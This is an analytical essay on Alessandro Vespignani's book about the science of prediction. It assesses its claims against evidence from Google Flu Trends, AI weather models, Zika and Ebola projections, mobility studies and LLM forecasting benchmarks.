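# Alessandro Vespignani's "L'algoritmo e l'oracolo": the argument for a science of prediction

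## What the book argues

*L'algoritmo e l'oracolo. Come la scienza predice il futuro e ci aiuta a cambiarlo* ("The algorithm and the oracle: how science predicts the future and helps us change it") is a popular science book by the physicist Alessandro Vespignani and the journalist Rosita Rijtano. Il Saggiatore published it in Italian in June 2019, at about 200 pages. Vespignani and Rijtano argue that data, computing power and mathematical models now let scientists forecast epidemics and social behaviour much as they forecast the weather, and that this gives forecasters a power that oracles once had. In December 2019 the book won first prize for books on the mathematical, physical and natural sciences at Italy's National Scientific Dissemination Awards, according to the Network Science Institute, which Vespignani directs. The awards, whose rules are in the Associazione Italiana del Libro's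 *Il Bando 2019* (2019), honour good popular science writing, so the prize doesn't show whether the book's claims are correct.

Vespignani earned a doctorate in physics in Rome in 1993. According to his official biography, Northeastern University's *Alessandro Vespignani*, he worked for several years on the structure of complex networks and now models how epidemics spread from place to place. His team modelled Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2016. Rijtano covers technology, social issues and organised crime, according to Journalismfund.eu's *Rosita Rijtano*, and has written for *La Repubblica* and *Vice*.

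This account draws on two documents. The fuller one is *The Oracle and the Algorithm*, the English proposal Il Saggiatore used to offer the book to foreign publishers. It contains a synopsis and part of an introduction. It lists Rosita Copioli as Vespignani's co-author, where the printed book has Rijtano, and it may differ from the printed text in other ways too. The other document is Alberto Felice De Toni's June 2021 review of the printed book. De Toni lists Vespignani's tools as complexity science, artificial intelligence and the mass of digital data, which agrees with the main argument in the proposal.

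In the proposal, the book has seven chapters. The first argues for a physics of society. The next two cover big data and the algorithms that learn from it, and include an attempt to forecast the book's own sales. Chapter four is about Google Flu Trends, a famous failure. Chapter five covers simulated worlds, chapter six humanitarian uses, and chapter seven the dangers of predictive power. The book ends with a short story about a day in a future where algorithms decide everything.

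### From a physics of nature to a physics of society

The argument starts with the success of physics. Astronomers learned to predict eclipses, which had once terrified people, and Vespignani and Copioli trace the progress from there through Galileo's telescope and Newton's laws to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. Quantum mechanics then forced physicists to state their predictions as probabilities, but it also let them understand the atom. Today anyone can look up the lunar eclipses of the coming centuries, and engineers can compute how a plane will fly before building any of it. Yet nobody can predict a financial crisis or a war in this way, or even, to use the proposal's example, gridlock near a traffic light. Vespignani and Copioli attribute this to the human beings at the centre of these events.

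The proposed physics of society treats the individual person as its basic unit, the "social atom". Families and workplaces are its molecules, which together form a social aggregate. One obvious and acknowledged weakness of the analogy is that people, unlike atoms, have a psychology that makes each of them different. A physics of society therefore works only if these differences matter less once enough people interact.

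Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century Belgian astronomer and statistician, made the first quantitative attempt to describe society. Impressed by classical mechanics, he used probability and statistics and arrived at the idea of the average man. Vespignani and Copioli think the project stalled because people seemed far too complicated for a set of equations and no one had enough information about how people relate to one another. The book argues that recent decades have supplied both the theory and the data Quetelet lacked.

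The theory comes from complexity science, the study of systems whose overall behaviour arises from many interacting parts with no leader or plan. The book describes its lesson as the end of the "queen bee myth". A queen bee does not give orders to the workers in her hive, and the elaborate hierarchy of an anthill arises from very simple interactions among many ants. Vespignani and Copioli extend this to flocks of birds and then to people, and argue that formulae can describe the spread of a fad or the polarisation of opinion.

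This changes what a theory of society has to describe. It can leave out most of what makes a person complicated and keep only the features of their dealings with others that bear on the phenomenon in question. A result from Vespignani's own research shows how far that can go. Treat a population as a network in which people are nodes and contacts are links. Infected people pass a disease along each link at some rate and recover at another rate, after which they can catch it again. Let λ be the first rate divided by the second. In a network whose links are otherwise random, the disease persists only if λ exceeds roughly

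⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩,

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of contacts per person and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the square of that number. If everybody has exactly ten contacts, the threshold is 10/100, or 0.1. But many real networks are closer to "scale-free": most nodes have few links and a handful have an enormous number. In 2001 Vespignani and the physicist Romualdo Pastor-Satorras showed that in such a network the threshold shrinks towards zero as the network grows, because the few giant hubs drive up ⟨k²⟩. Even a feebly infectious disease can then keep circulating. Nothing in the calculation refers to why anyone has the contacts they have.

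That is a real law about a leaderless system, but it falls short of a forecast, since someone can know that a disease can persist without knowing where it will be next month. Vespignani and Copioli also point out that in a connected world small disturbances can spread through an entire system, sometimes with catastrophic results. Such a system may obey simple rules and still be very hard to predict. Order without a leader makes a science of society possible, but the argument relies on the data for the further claim that society is predictable.

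The data are digital traces. Phones record where people go, search engines record what they want to know, and card payments reveal their standard of living. Wearable sensors can register who meets whom. Vespignani and Copioli compare these traces to the telescope because they let scientists see what earlier theorists of society could only guess at. "But these are simply data," the proposal continues, "so neither prediction nor control". Its introduction, adapting a remark by the mathematician Henri Poincaré, says that a stack of bricks does not make a house. Somebody has to build a model that combines the data and projects them forward.

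In the book's account, a science of prediction should be built on the computer, which has grown from a calculating tool into a laboratory. A chemist can repeat a reaction under changed conditions. Nobody can rerun a real epidemic, but a modeller can simulate it again with fewer flights and see what happens.

### Two kinds of model

The proposal uses the seasons to explain its central distinction. Most Italians can forecast that temperatures in August will lie between 20 and 30 °C because they have lived through earlier Augusts. They don't need to know why August is warm. A pattern-learning model makes this kind of forecast, using regularities in past data without stating why they hold. Machine learning applies the same approach to regularities that are too complex for a person to spot. The algorithm extracts the rules from many examples, rather than programmers writing them. The book's third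 chapter covers applications such as predicting people's taste in films, their political leanings, their risk of disease and whether their marriage is about to end.

One can also derive that August will be warm from the laws of planetary motion and the Earth's position relative to the Sun. This is a mechanistic model, which forecasts by computing forward from explicit rules about how the system works. Weather forecasters use equations that describe how temperature, pressure and wind change from one moment to the next, and a computer applies them repeatedly, starting from the current state of the atmosphere.

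The two models agree about August in Rome, but the orbital model also works in cases that the record does not cover. A forecaster who had only Roman temperatures might expect a warm August in Buenos Aires as well, while one who knew the Earth's orbit and the tilt of its axis would expect winter. Vespignani and Copioli have this advantage in mind when they write that such models do not foresee "by analogy to the past" but generate the future. To build such a model, however, the modeller must know the rules. Physicists know the rules for planets, but a modeller of people must estimate or assume a good deal, such as how often strangers come close enough to infect each other, or how many people stay at home once they are frightened.

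The book's fifth chapter applies the mechanistic approach to society through what it calls synthetic worlds. A modeller starts with a map of where people live; the proposal mentions LandScan, a database that estimates the world's population down to one square kilometre. The modeller then fills each square with simulated people who statistically match the real inhabitants in age, household, job and travel. No simulated person corresponds to a real one, but each neighbourhood has the right number of children and commuters. To forecast an epidemic, the modeller infects somebody and runs the simulation many times, because chance decides who infects whom. If an outbreak reaches a given city in 300 runs out of 1,000, the forecast probability is 30 percent. Vespignani and Copioli liken the result to a videogame in which the events are, in probability, what would happen in reality. They want to extend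 it from epidemics to the evacuation of a stadium and even to a thermonuclear attack.

Vespignani has also made the comparison with weather forecasting to professional audiences. In the abstract of a keynote lecture, *Data Science and Epidemiology*, he describes large models of infectious disease as "analogous to meteorology" and says they produce near-real-time forecasts of how large an epidemic will grow and how likely it is to spread.

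### Anderson's "end of theory" and Google Flu Trends

In *The End of Theory* (2008), Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of the technology magazine *Wired*, argued that scientists don't need to model mechanisms if pattern-learning models work well enough. Every scientific model, he reasoned, is an approximation that later turns out to be wrong somewhere, as Newton's did at the scale of the atom, and scientists put up with models because they had too little data to do without them. He pointed to Google, which succeeds in ranking web pages and matching advertisements to them without any theory of why one page is better than another. With data on that scale, he concluded, science can do the same: "Correlation is enough." He applied this to human behaviour in particular, and was ready to throw out every theory of it, from linguistics to sociology.

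The proposal reports Anderson's claim in its outline of chapter two but does not answer it there by name. The answer has to come from the rest of the argument, and only part of that addresses what Anderson claimed. The line about bricks and houses is a weak objection, because Anderson never proposed leaving the data unanalyzed; he proposed that statistical algorithms find the patterns. The two sides disagree about whether patterns are enough once an algorithm has found them, and the book offers a case on that question.

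Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008, five months after Anderson's essay. *Algorithmic futures* (Duclos, 2019) describes how engineers took the 50 million most common search terms in the United States and compared their popularity in each region with figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness between 2003 and 2008. The figures came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The engineers kept the 45 terms that together tracked the visits best. Searches are available immediately, while official figures take a week or two to compile, so the system could estimate current flu levels before the CDC reported them. It did not model how flu spreads. At first it did fairly well, and Google extended it to 29 countries.

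In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that Flu Trends was estimating more than double the CDC's proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness. *The Parable of Google Flu*, which Vespignani wrote with David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and Gary King, gave the fullest diagnosis in *Science* in 2014, and the book's fourth chapter is named after it. The four found that the overestimates extended beyond that winter, with Flu Trends too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013.

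They then compared it with a much cruder method, which projected the current level of flu from the CDC's own reports, about two weeks old on arrival, and adjusted for the time of year. Over the test period, the average error of this projection was 0.311, about a third smaller than the 0.486 for Flu Trends. Even three-week-old CDC data did better than Flu Trends. A model that combined Flu Trends with CDC data did best, with an average error of 0.232.

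*The Parable of Google Flu* gives two main explanations. One is overfitting, which means fitting a model to accidents in the data. Google had 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 data points to match. If one unrelated term in 100,000 happened to follow the flu curve, there would be 500 false matches. The engineers did have to weed out searches about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. The paper calls the original system "part flu detector, part winter detector", and it missed the 2009 swine flu, which arrived outside the usual season. The other explanation is that Google constantly changed the search engine that produced the data. It began to suggest related searches to users, including searches for flu treatments, so a rise in those searches could reflect the new feature rather than more illness.

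Google's explanation, which Duclos also reports, was that alarming news coverage in the winter of 2012–13 led healthy people to search for information about flu. Lazer, Kennedy, King and Vespignani allow that this may have contributed. But panic over one winter cannot explain two years of overestimates, and the system had not made errors of this kind during earlier flu scares, so their emphasis on the search engine seems better supported. It is still an inference by outsiders, because Google never published the 45 search terms. The company closed the service in August 2015.

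The Flu Trends case counts against Anderson insofar as it shows fairly conclusively that a huge quantity of data does not make up for measuring the wrong thing. It shows less about whether prediction requires mechanisms, because the projection that beat Google was itself a pattern-learning model that extrapolated from past flu reports and the calendar. The missed pandemic of 2009 is better evidence for the book's position, since a system trained on ordinary winters failed in a situation its data did not cover. The combined model did best, so the searches did hold useful information. In *Twitter*, a reply to a letter about their paper, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) stressed that the troubles of Flu Trends are not inherent to big data and that such data should supplement older methods. This is a much milder position than a general defence of theory.

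### The strongest claims

Vespignani and Copioli also make several much larger claims in the proposal. They say that psychohistory "has now become a reality". The word comes from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, where it means a mathematics of mass behaviour. The National Academies' *A Beautiful Math* (2006) describes it as borrowing the methods of physics to forecast, and also influence, the course of political and social events. Vespignani and Copioli say that computers could predict civil wars, gunfights, fatal accidents and anomalous migrations as forecasters now predict next weekend's weather. They think the method could apply to every branch of society, and they describe "a future without secrets, a future we can control" as almost within reach.

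The proposal's boldest figure is that "90 percent of the things we do are easily foreseeable." It gives no source for this and does not define what is being counted. The sentence follows a passage about the social aggregate, so it may be a claim about crowds, but its wording is about what each of us does. These claims are different because an epidemiologist may know quite well how many people will take the train to Milan on Monday without knowing whether a particular person will be on it. Asimov's psychohistory dealt only with masses.

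The sociologist Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra (2026) describes a related confusion in *Machine Demons*, an essay on the revival of predictive social science through machine learning. He argues that enthusiasts mix up two ideals, Auguste Comte's "social physics" and Pierre-Simon Laplace's clockwork universe, in which enough data and computing power yield exact prediction. Vespignani's book invites the same confusion by tracing prediction from planetary orbits to the social atom, although its forecasts are always probabilities.

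The publisher, Il Saggiatore, makes even bolder claims. On a page for foreign buyers, titled *The Oracle and the Algorithm*, it asks whether mathematics and physics could predict everything and replies that "thanks to the data revolution, we can". In its Italian blurb for *L'algoritmo e l'oracolo*, it says that artificial seers are already forecasting our whole lives. Vespignani and Copioli are more careful in places. They concede that the techniques have room for improvement, and early in the proposal they write that, for now, we seem unable to predict epidemics or govern wars.

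## How well the forecasts work: weather, epidemics and social behaviour

### Weather

Vespignani and Copioli use the weather as an example of successful forecasting, and it is an excellent one. Physicists know the equations of the atmosphere, instruments measure it around the clock, and forecasters can check every forecast within days, so they soon find out whether a change to a model helped. Kocsis and Baran (2026) report in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* that weather services have run models based on physics since the 1950s. In 1992 the European and American centres began to run them many times from slightly different starting conditions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now computes 51 forecasts of the next 15 days, four times a day, and calculates probabilities from them, as the book's epidemic modellers do with their own simulations.

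The physicists Luca Gammaitoni and Angelo Vulpiani published a popular book on prediction in Italy around the same time as Vespignani's. According to Barone's review (2019), *La difficile arte di fare previsioni, soprattutto sul futuro*, they require a valid forecast to be unambiguous, to be scientifically checkable by others, and to concern an event the forecaster cannot influence. A rain forecast easily meets all three requirements. Barone calls forecasting the human world hopeless, which is close to the opposite of Vespignani's view.

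Could one forecast the weather without the equations? Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, take up this question as a direct reply to Anderson. The simplest way to forecast from data alone is to search the records for a day very like today and predict that tomorrow will resemble the day that followed it. A theorem of Poincaré guarantees that a deterministic system confined to a limited range of states will eventually come back close to where it was. The trouble is how long this takes. The mathematician Mark Kac proved that the average wait is inversely proportional to the probability of finding the system in the region in question. If D variables effectively describe the system, and the match must be good to within a fraction ε in each of them, that probability is proportional to ε^D. The record therefore needs a length of roughly

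ε^(−D).

For ten variables and a tolerance of 5 percent, the record would need 20^10 entries, or about ten trillion. At one entry a day, it would have to cover some 28 billion years, about twice the age of the universe.

The formula leaves out a constant, but it correctly describes how the number of entries needed grows with the effective dimension. Hosni and Vulpiani report that in a simplified climate model, about 100 entries were enough for a match within 1 percent when the effective dimension was 3.1, but at least a billion were needed when it was 6.6. Tides can be predicted from past records because their effective dimension is only about three or four. *Prediction and Inference* (2024), a later version of the argument, notes that Lord Kelvin and George Darwin predicted them well from past water levels at a single place. It puts the weather's effective dimension in the thousands. In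 the 1960s, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried to forecast the weather from old charts, without success.

Physicists also made progress by leaving out detail. In the 1920s, Lewis Fry Richardson had the right idea of solving the equations of the atmosphere starting from its present state, but his equations also described fast waves that have no bearing on the weather. John von Neumann and Jule Charney later made forecasting practical by using equations that left those waves out. Hosni and Vulpiani conclude that finding the right level of description is something of an art. This history supports the book's view that a theory of society can ignore most of what makes people complicated. It also means that researchers have to find out what they can safely ignore for each social phenomenon.

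Machine learning has since complicated this argument. In 2023 Huawei, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA presented weather models that contain no explicit equations of the atmosphere and forecast about as well as ECMWF's physical model. ECMWF put its own machine-learning model into regular service in February 2025 and added a version that gives probabilities in July 2025. Kocsis and Baran note that the machine-learning model produces forecasts ten times faster than the physical model and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

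*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of AI and physical weather models supported by the World Meteorological Organization. It covers 122 ten-day forecasts for 2024, a year chosen because developers had not trained most of the AI models on its weather. For temperatures roughly five kilometres up, AI models that adopted DeepMind's design had errors similar to those of ECMWF's physical model, and ECMWF's own AI model had smaller errors.

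These scores make the AI models look somewhat better than they are. A forecast that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, once for predicting a storm where there was none and once for missing the real one. A model trained to minimise this kind of error therefore learns to blur small features. The Chinese model had the lowest errors after day seven and also the blurriest forecasts. AI models also tend to make tropical cyclones too weak, and they produce only some of the quantities that weather services need. Several centres now use hybrids, in which an AI forecast guides the large-scale pattern of a physical model and the physical model calculates the rest.

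The ranking also depends on what one forecasts. In *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, Hahner and Zampieri (2026) found that the AI model gained about a day of skill over physical models for nearly all the marine variables they tested. Kocsis and Baran compared wind forecasts with measurements at 9,246 stations between July and November 2025 and found that the physical model was clearly better at every forecast range. Statistically correcting both forecasts removed much of the gap. Part of the difference may come from the AI model's coarser grid, which is about 30 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physical model.

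All this weakens the book's preference for explicit equations. Vespignani and Copioli contrast generating the future with reasoning by analogy, but the AI weather models do both. They learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, then apply what they have learned repeatedly, starting from today. Hosni and Vulpiani's arithmetic still holds for the search for a past day that matches today in every respect, but a neural network can draw on many days that each match in part. Their further claim, that a forecaster without a theory can only look for complete matches, no longer looks right.

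The AI models still depend on physics, however. Five of the six in the comparison were trained on ERA5, an ECMWF archive of reconstructed global weather. ECMWF produces it by running a physical model over past periods and correcting it with observations, which fills the gaps between measurements with physically plausible values. Physics is thus used largely to prepare the data rather than to make the forecast. Society has no comparable equations or archive, and this seems a bigger obstacle to the book's analogy than the choice between two kinds of model.

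### Epidemics: the Zika model

Vespignani offers the Zika epidemic as evidence that the weather forecaster's method can work for people. In early 2016 the virus was spreading through South America, and the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency. Zika is usually mild, but a woman who catches it during pregnancy may have a child with microcephaly, in which the head and brain do not grow properly. Rio de Janeiro was about to host the Olympics, with 17,000 athletes and over half a million visitors expected. Vespignani's team had to work out where the virus would spread.

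Zika spreads mainly through the bites of *Aedes* mosquitoes, so the model had to include both people and mosquitoes, which infect each other. The team used climate data and catches from mosquito traps to map the insects to within a few kilometres. It combined these maps with human population data, as in the synthetic worlds of chapter five, and added a database of flights, commutes and daily errands in more than 190 countries. Travel matters a great deal because people carry the virus much further than mosquitoes do.

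The first run projected that 80 percent of the population would be infected, which was plainly too many. Vespignani said this was because the model ignored living conditions. Someone in a city-centre apartment, or in any house with fly screens, is less likely to catch the virus than someone in a poor suburb. Vespignani and Copioli write that once the team added socioeconomic data, the estimates became realistic and were "then confirmed by what happened in subsequent months". They do not give the new estimates. Northeastern University's *Underreporting of Zika is rife; researchers project epidemic's spread* puts the share affected at 15 percent in Brazil, 10 percent in Puerto Rico and 8 percent in Colombia.

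The correction shows a strength of mechanistic models, since an absurd result led the modeller to a missing mechanism. But Vespignani knew that 80 percent was wrong before he changed the model, so the repaired model's agreement with the epidemic so far is weak evidence that it could predict the rest. Only results produced before the events can show that, and publication dates help identify them. The team posted a first version, *Projected spread of Zika virus in the Americas*, on July 28, 2016. The journal version, *Spread of Zika virus in the Americas*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, appeared on April 25, 2017.

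Much of the paper reconstructs the past. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the virus reached Brazil between August 2013 and April 2014, more than a year before doctors there confirmed any transmission. The Network Science Institute's *Tracking the arrival and spread of Zika* (2017) points out that this rules out the World Cup of June 2014, which had been suspected of bringing the virus in. The estimate agrees well with the epidemiological and genetic findings cited in *Comparing sources of mobility for modelling the epidemic spread of Zika virus*, which put the arrival between October 2013 and April 2014.

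Fewer of the Zika results are forecasts. The simulated infection curves run through February 2017, so at most the months after July 2016 count as a forecast, and even those had passed when the journal version came out. The proposal also mentions projections for 2017 and 2018. Before the Olympics, Vespignani said the Games would add extremely little risk because they would hardly increase air travel from affected areas. The team also projected births to infected mothers through December 2017, which was still a forecast in April 2017. Its microcephaly figures are closer to scenarios, because they are estimates of the number of cases under several assumed levels of risk.

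The clearest numerical check is of how many infections travellers had brought into the continental United States by early October 2016. The model estimated 57,910, while an estimate based on CDC data was about 83,700. The Network Science Institute calls these figures comparable, although the model's is about 30 percent lower. This is a respectable result for a disease that mostly goes unreported. But the CDC-based figure is itself an estimate, and the comparison was published after the fact, so it does not show what the team had predicted in advance.

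Observations of Zika were sparse. In Colombia, for example, the virus probably arrived between January and April 2015, but the authorities didn't declare an outbreak until October. Researchers who later modelled the Colombian epidemic had no accurate record of how infections entered the country, so they used 1,189 simulated epidemics from Zhang and colleagues' model instead. Weather forecasters can check the next day whether it rained, but Zika researchers had to use simulations in place of some missing observations, so "confirmed" is too strong a word for the remaining agreement between the model and the data.

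### The 90 percent claim

The proposal's statement that 90 percent of what we do is easily foreseeable probably comes from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010). This is a guess, because the proposal does not cite the paper. But the figure is close, and the work came from Vespignani's university, which announced it under the headline *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010).

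The physicists studied something much narrower than human behaviour. They took three months of records from 50,000 mobile phone users and noted, for each hour, which phone tower was closest when the person used the phone. A tower covers about three square kilometres. The typical user's location was missing for about 70 percent of the hours, so the physicists estimated what a full record would look like, and they dropped the 5,000 users with the largest gaps.

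For each remaining user they estimated the entropy S, which measures in bits how uncertain the next location is to someone who knows the user's history. Let N be the number of places the user visits and Π the highest success rate that any prediction algorithm could reach. A result known as Fano's inequality then gives

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1),

where H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). The first term is the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right. The second is the uncertainty about which of the other places is the true one when the guess is wrong. A typical user had an entropy of about 0.8 bits, as if hesitating between 1.74 places, while someone moving at random would have been in any of about 64. Putting Π = 0.93 and N = 64 into the formula gives 0.37 + 0.42, or roughly 0.8.

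So 93 percent is the most any algorithm can achieve on these data, and the calculation does not provide an algorithm that achieves it. Song and colleagues also give a lower bound of about 70 percent, which is the success rate of guessing that people are wherever they usually are at that hour of the week. The rate rises to about 90 percent at night and drops around lunch and in the early evening, so predicting that people are at home at night accounts for much of the success.

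Others have since come close to the theoretical limit. Lu, Wetter and colleagues, in *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, studied 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire and put that limit at 88 percent. Simple models that predict the next place from previous ones reached 87 to 95 percent, depending on the type of trajectory. However, *From A to B* (2016) notes that limits above 90 percent come from studies that predict where a person will be in the next time interval. A morning at the same desk then counts as several correct predictions, though it is more interesting to predict when the person will leave and where they will go.

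Even taken at face value, the figure is not evidence that elections or financial crises can be predicted. People go home every day and phone companies record it, but nobody has hundreds of comparable crises to learn from. A high success rate can also be useless when the event is rare. Someone who predicts every morning that no war will begin that day will nearly always be right. The result is still good news for epidemic modelling, which depends on data about where people go, and Song mentioned this use in the university's announcement.

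### Life outcomes and world events

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) reported a much harder test of prediction about individuals in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Their Fragile Families Challenge used data from a study that had followed American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit", the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams could train their models on the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers hid the other outcomes and used some of them for the final scores.

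The score was

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts the average for everybody scores 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables, which an expert had picked, did almost as well. The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions lay much closer to one another than to the truth, and they mostly failed on the same families. This suggests that the limit lay more in the data, or in the lives themselves, than in the algorithms.

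Salganik and colleagues stress that their study covers only six outcomes in one setting, and the data left out genetics and geography for privacy reasons. A defender of the physics of society could add that the field never claimed to predict what happens to single families, and that a city's eviction rate may be quite predictable even if nobody can say who will lose their home. That is a fair defence of forecasts about social aggregates, but it doesn't support the predictions about individuals in the book's third chapter.

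Some traits do seem easier to predict. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict these two traits about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. Abilities last for years, whereas an eviction may follow from one bad month, so it would not be surprising if abilities were more predictable. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) conducted in-depth interviews with 40 families from a long-running study. They think the sources of unpredictability they found may apply broadly.

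Pardo-Guerra judges that machine learning has not, in general, made social scientists better at prediction. Forecasting world events may be becoming an exception. In forecasting tournaments, participants give the probability that a particular event will happen by a particular date. Their answers are graded with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts that in 2023 the language model GPT-4 did not do significantly better than this in a live tournament. On ForecastBench, a continually updated test, leading models of 2024 scored 0.136 on their own and 0.122 when given the crowd's forecast. The general public scored 0.121, and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in such tournaments, scored 0.096.

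By November 2025 an AI system had caught up with the superforecasters on ForecastBench. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system combines language models that search the news, a supervisor that reconciles their separate forecasts of the same event, and a statistical correction for their known biases. This fast progress supports the book's optimism better than anything in the proposal does. But matching the best human forecasters is still a long way from knowing the future. A forecaster who gave a probability of 69 percent to the actual outcome of every question would also score 0.096. Skill also varies with the kind of question, according to *Future Is Unevenly Distributed: Forecasting Ability of LLMs Depends on What We're Asking* (2025).

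Tests of this kind are becoming more like the daily checks on weather forecasts. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading AI models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. Every match began after the models' training data ended, so none could have memorised a result. The models differed in how well their confidence matched their accuracy and in how sensibly they bet, even when their predictions agreed.

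*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a paper on training language models to forecast, accepts that predictability in social systems has a limit but adds that nobody yet knows where it lies. The systems that have come closest to that limit on world events read the news and draw on patterns in text, rather than simulating a population of social atoms. They descend from the pattern-learning models that Vespignani thought it necessary to go beyond.

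## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

According to its subtitle, *L'algoritmo e l'oracolo* is about how science predicts the future and helps us change it. Vespignani and Copioli point out that forecasts of tropical storms save thousands of lives every year because authorities use them to order evacuations. Evacuations change who gets hurt but not the storm's path, so acting on the forecast doesn't make it wrong. In an epidemic, however, the people who hear the forecast also spread the disease. If an alarming forecast keeps them at home, fewer of them fall ill and the forecast turns out too high.

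Such a forecast is self-defeating because it leads people to act in ways that keep it from coming true. A self-fulfilling forecast leads people to act in ways that make it come true, as when a rumour that a bank will fail prompts depositors to withdraw their money. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* uses the term "reflexive prediction" for forecasts that people's responses can affect in this way, and finds the same difficulty in managing endangered species.

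The proposal does not discuss how people react to a published forecast, but Vespignani had raised the problem ten years before the book, in *Predicting the Behavior of Techno-Social Systems* (2009). That paper considers systems such as air travel and the internet, in which people and infrastructure shape each other. In normal times these systems settle into a steady state, and one can imagine forecasting from data about that state. A pandemic or a natural disaster drives them into "unknown territory". Public forecasts make prediction harder still because, unlike in physics, "the predictions themselves are part of the system dynamic."

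Vespignani called for large-scale data on how people react during crises, models of how the perception of risk changes behaviour, and real-time monitoring to feed those models. He thought more accurate models would solve only part of the problem. People's reactions to forecasts are a different obstacle from the shortage of data that held Quetelet back. Phone records can show where people went last month, but not how they will respond to a forecast nobody has published yet.

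Vespignani has also discussed this subject outside the book. In *Towards a Characterization of Behavior-Disease Models* (2011), Perra, Balcan and colleagues, including Vespignani, argued that models without people's reactions can do very well in mild epidemics but are of limited use once fear of the disease changes how people live. In the abstract of his 2018 keynote, subtitled "more than forecast", Vespignani valued models partly because they help officials choose between interventions, an idea close to the second half of the book's subtitle. He contrasted epidemics with the weather in Northeastern University's *COVID data revolutionized disease projection models* (2025): "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway." But if everyone becomes more careful during an epidemic, he went on, the epidemic spreads differently.

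### Ebola in 2014

Vespignani and Copioli present the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 as a successful early test of the team's system, but they give no figures. At the end of August 2014, when health authorities had counted about 3,000 cases, Vespignani told *Science* that if trends continued, there would be around 10,000 cases by September 24 and hundreds of thousands in the following months. He stressed that the projection assumed no increase in control efforts. By September 23, the World Health Organization had counted about 6,600 cases.

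The CDC published a much more famous projection that September. It calculated that, without further intervention or changes in behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by January 20, 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. When the epidemic ended in 2016, roughly 28,600 cases had been reported, including those in Guinea.

The 1.4 million figure includes an allowance for unreported cases, while the 28,600 that people often compare it with does not. The two figures also cover different countries and periods. A fairer comparison is between the uncorrected projection of 550,000 and the roughly 19,000 cases that Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported by late January 2015. By that measure, the projection was about 29 times too high, rather than 49 times.

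Even the smaller gap could have more than one cause. Foreign governments built treatment units, burial teams replaced funerals at which mourners touched the body, and many families became more careful without being told to. All of this would have reduced cases. But the CDC also assumed that cases would keep growing exponentially for months. Real outbreaks can slow down sooner for reasons that a simple model leaves out, such as the virus running out of people to infect within a village or a circle of relatives. Since nobody can rerun the epidemic without the response, the final count fits both a response that worked and a model that overestimated cases.

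Vespignani's short-term projection was about 50 percent above the official count after less than four weeks, before most of the foreign help had arrived. This suggests that extending the trend gave figures that were somewhat too high, but the evidence is weak because the official count missed many cases.

It is also unclear how far the projection defeated itself, because we don't know how much of the response it caused. President Obama announced the US military's Ebola mission a week before the CDC published its figures. Officials may have seen the figures earlier, and the publicity may have brought in more help, but governments had other reasons to act, including the cases already reported.

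A modeller could learn more by putting what people actually did into the model. The CDC calculated that the epidemic would begin to decline once about 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or in other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone. If the model reproduces the real epidemic when given the true percentage for each month, the response becomes a credible explanation for the gap between forecast and outcome. If it still produces far too many cases, something is wrong with the model.

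### Scenarios and forecasts

The CDC's figure of 1.4 million was a scenario, a description of what would happen if certain conditions held. A forecast gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes, so it has to account for the chance that people will change their behaviour. Vespignani has stressed this difference since Covid-19. In *Analisi e intelligence epidemiologica nelle prime fasi della pandemia*, the slides for a hearing before Italy's parliamentary inquiry into the pandemic, he wrote that scenarios are not forecasts, followed by three exclamation marks.

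In the Senato della Repubblica's transcript *Audizione di Alessandro Vespignani* (2025), Vespignani explained that modellers use scenarios to answer practical questions such as "if we do this, roughly what happens?" The assumptions about the future never match what people eventually do, so modellers hope only that the real outcome will fall between the best and worst cases. Their contracts oblige them to include a worst case as a benchmark for judging other courses of action. Vespignani complained that this is the one scenario everybody discusses, even though it will basically never happen.

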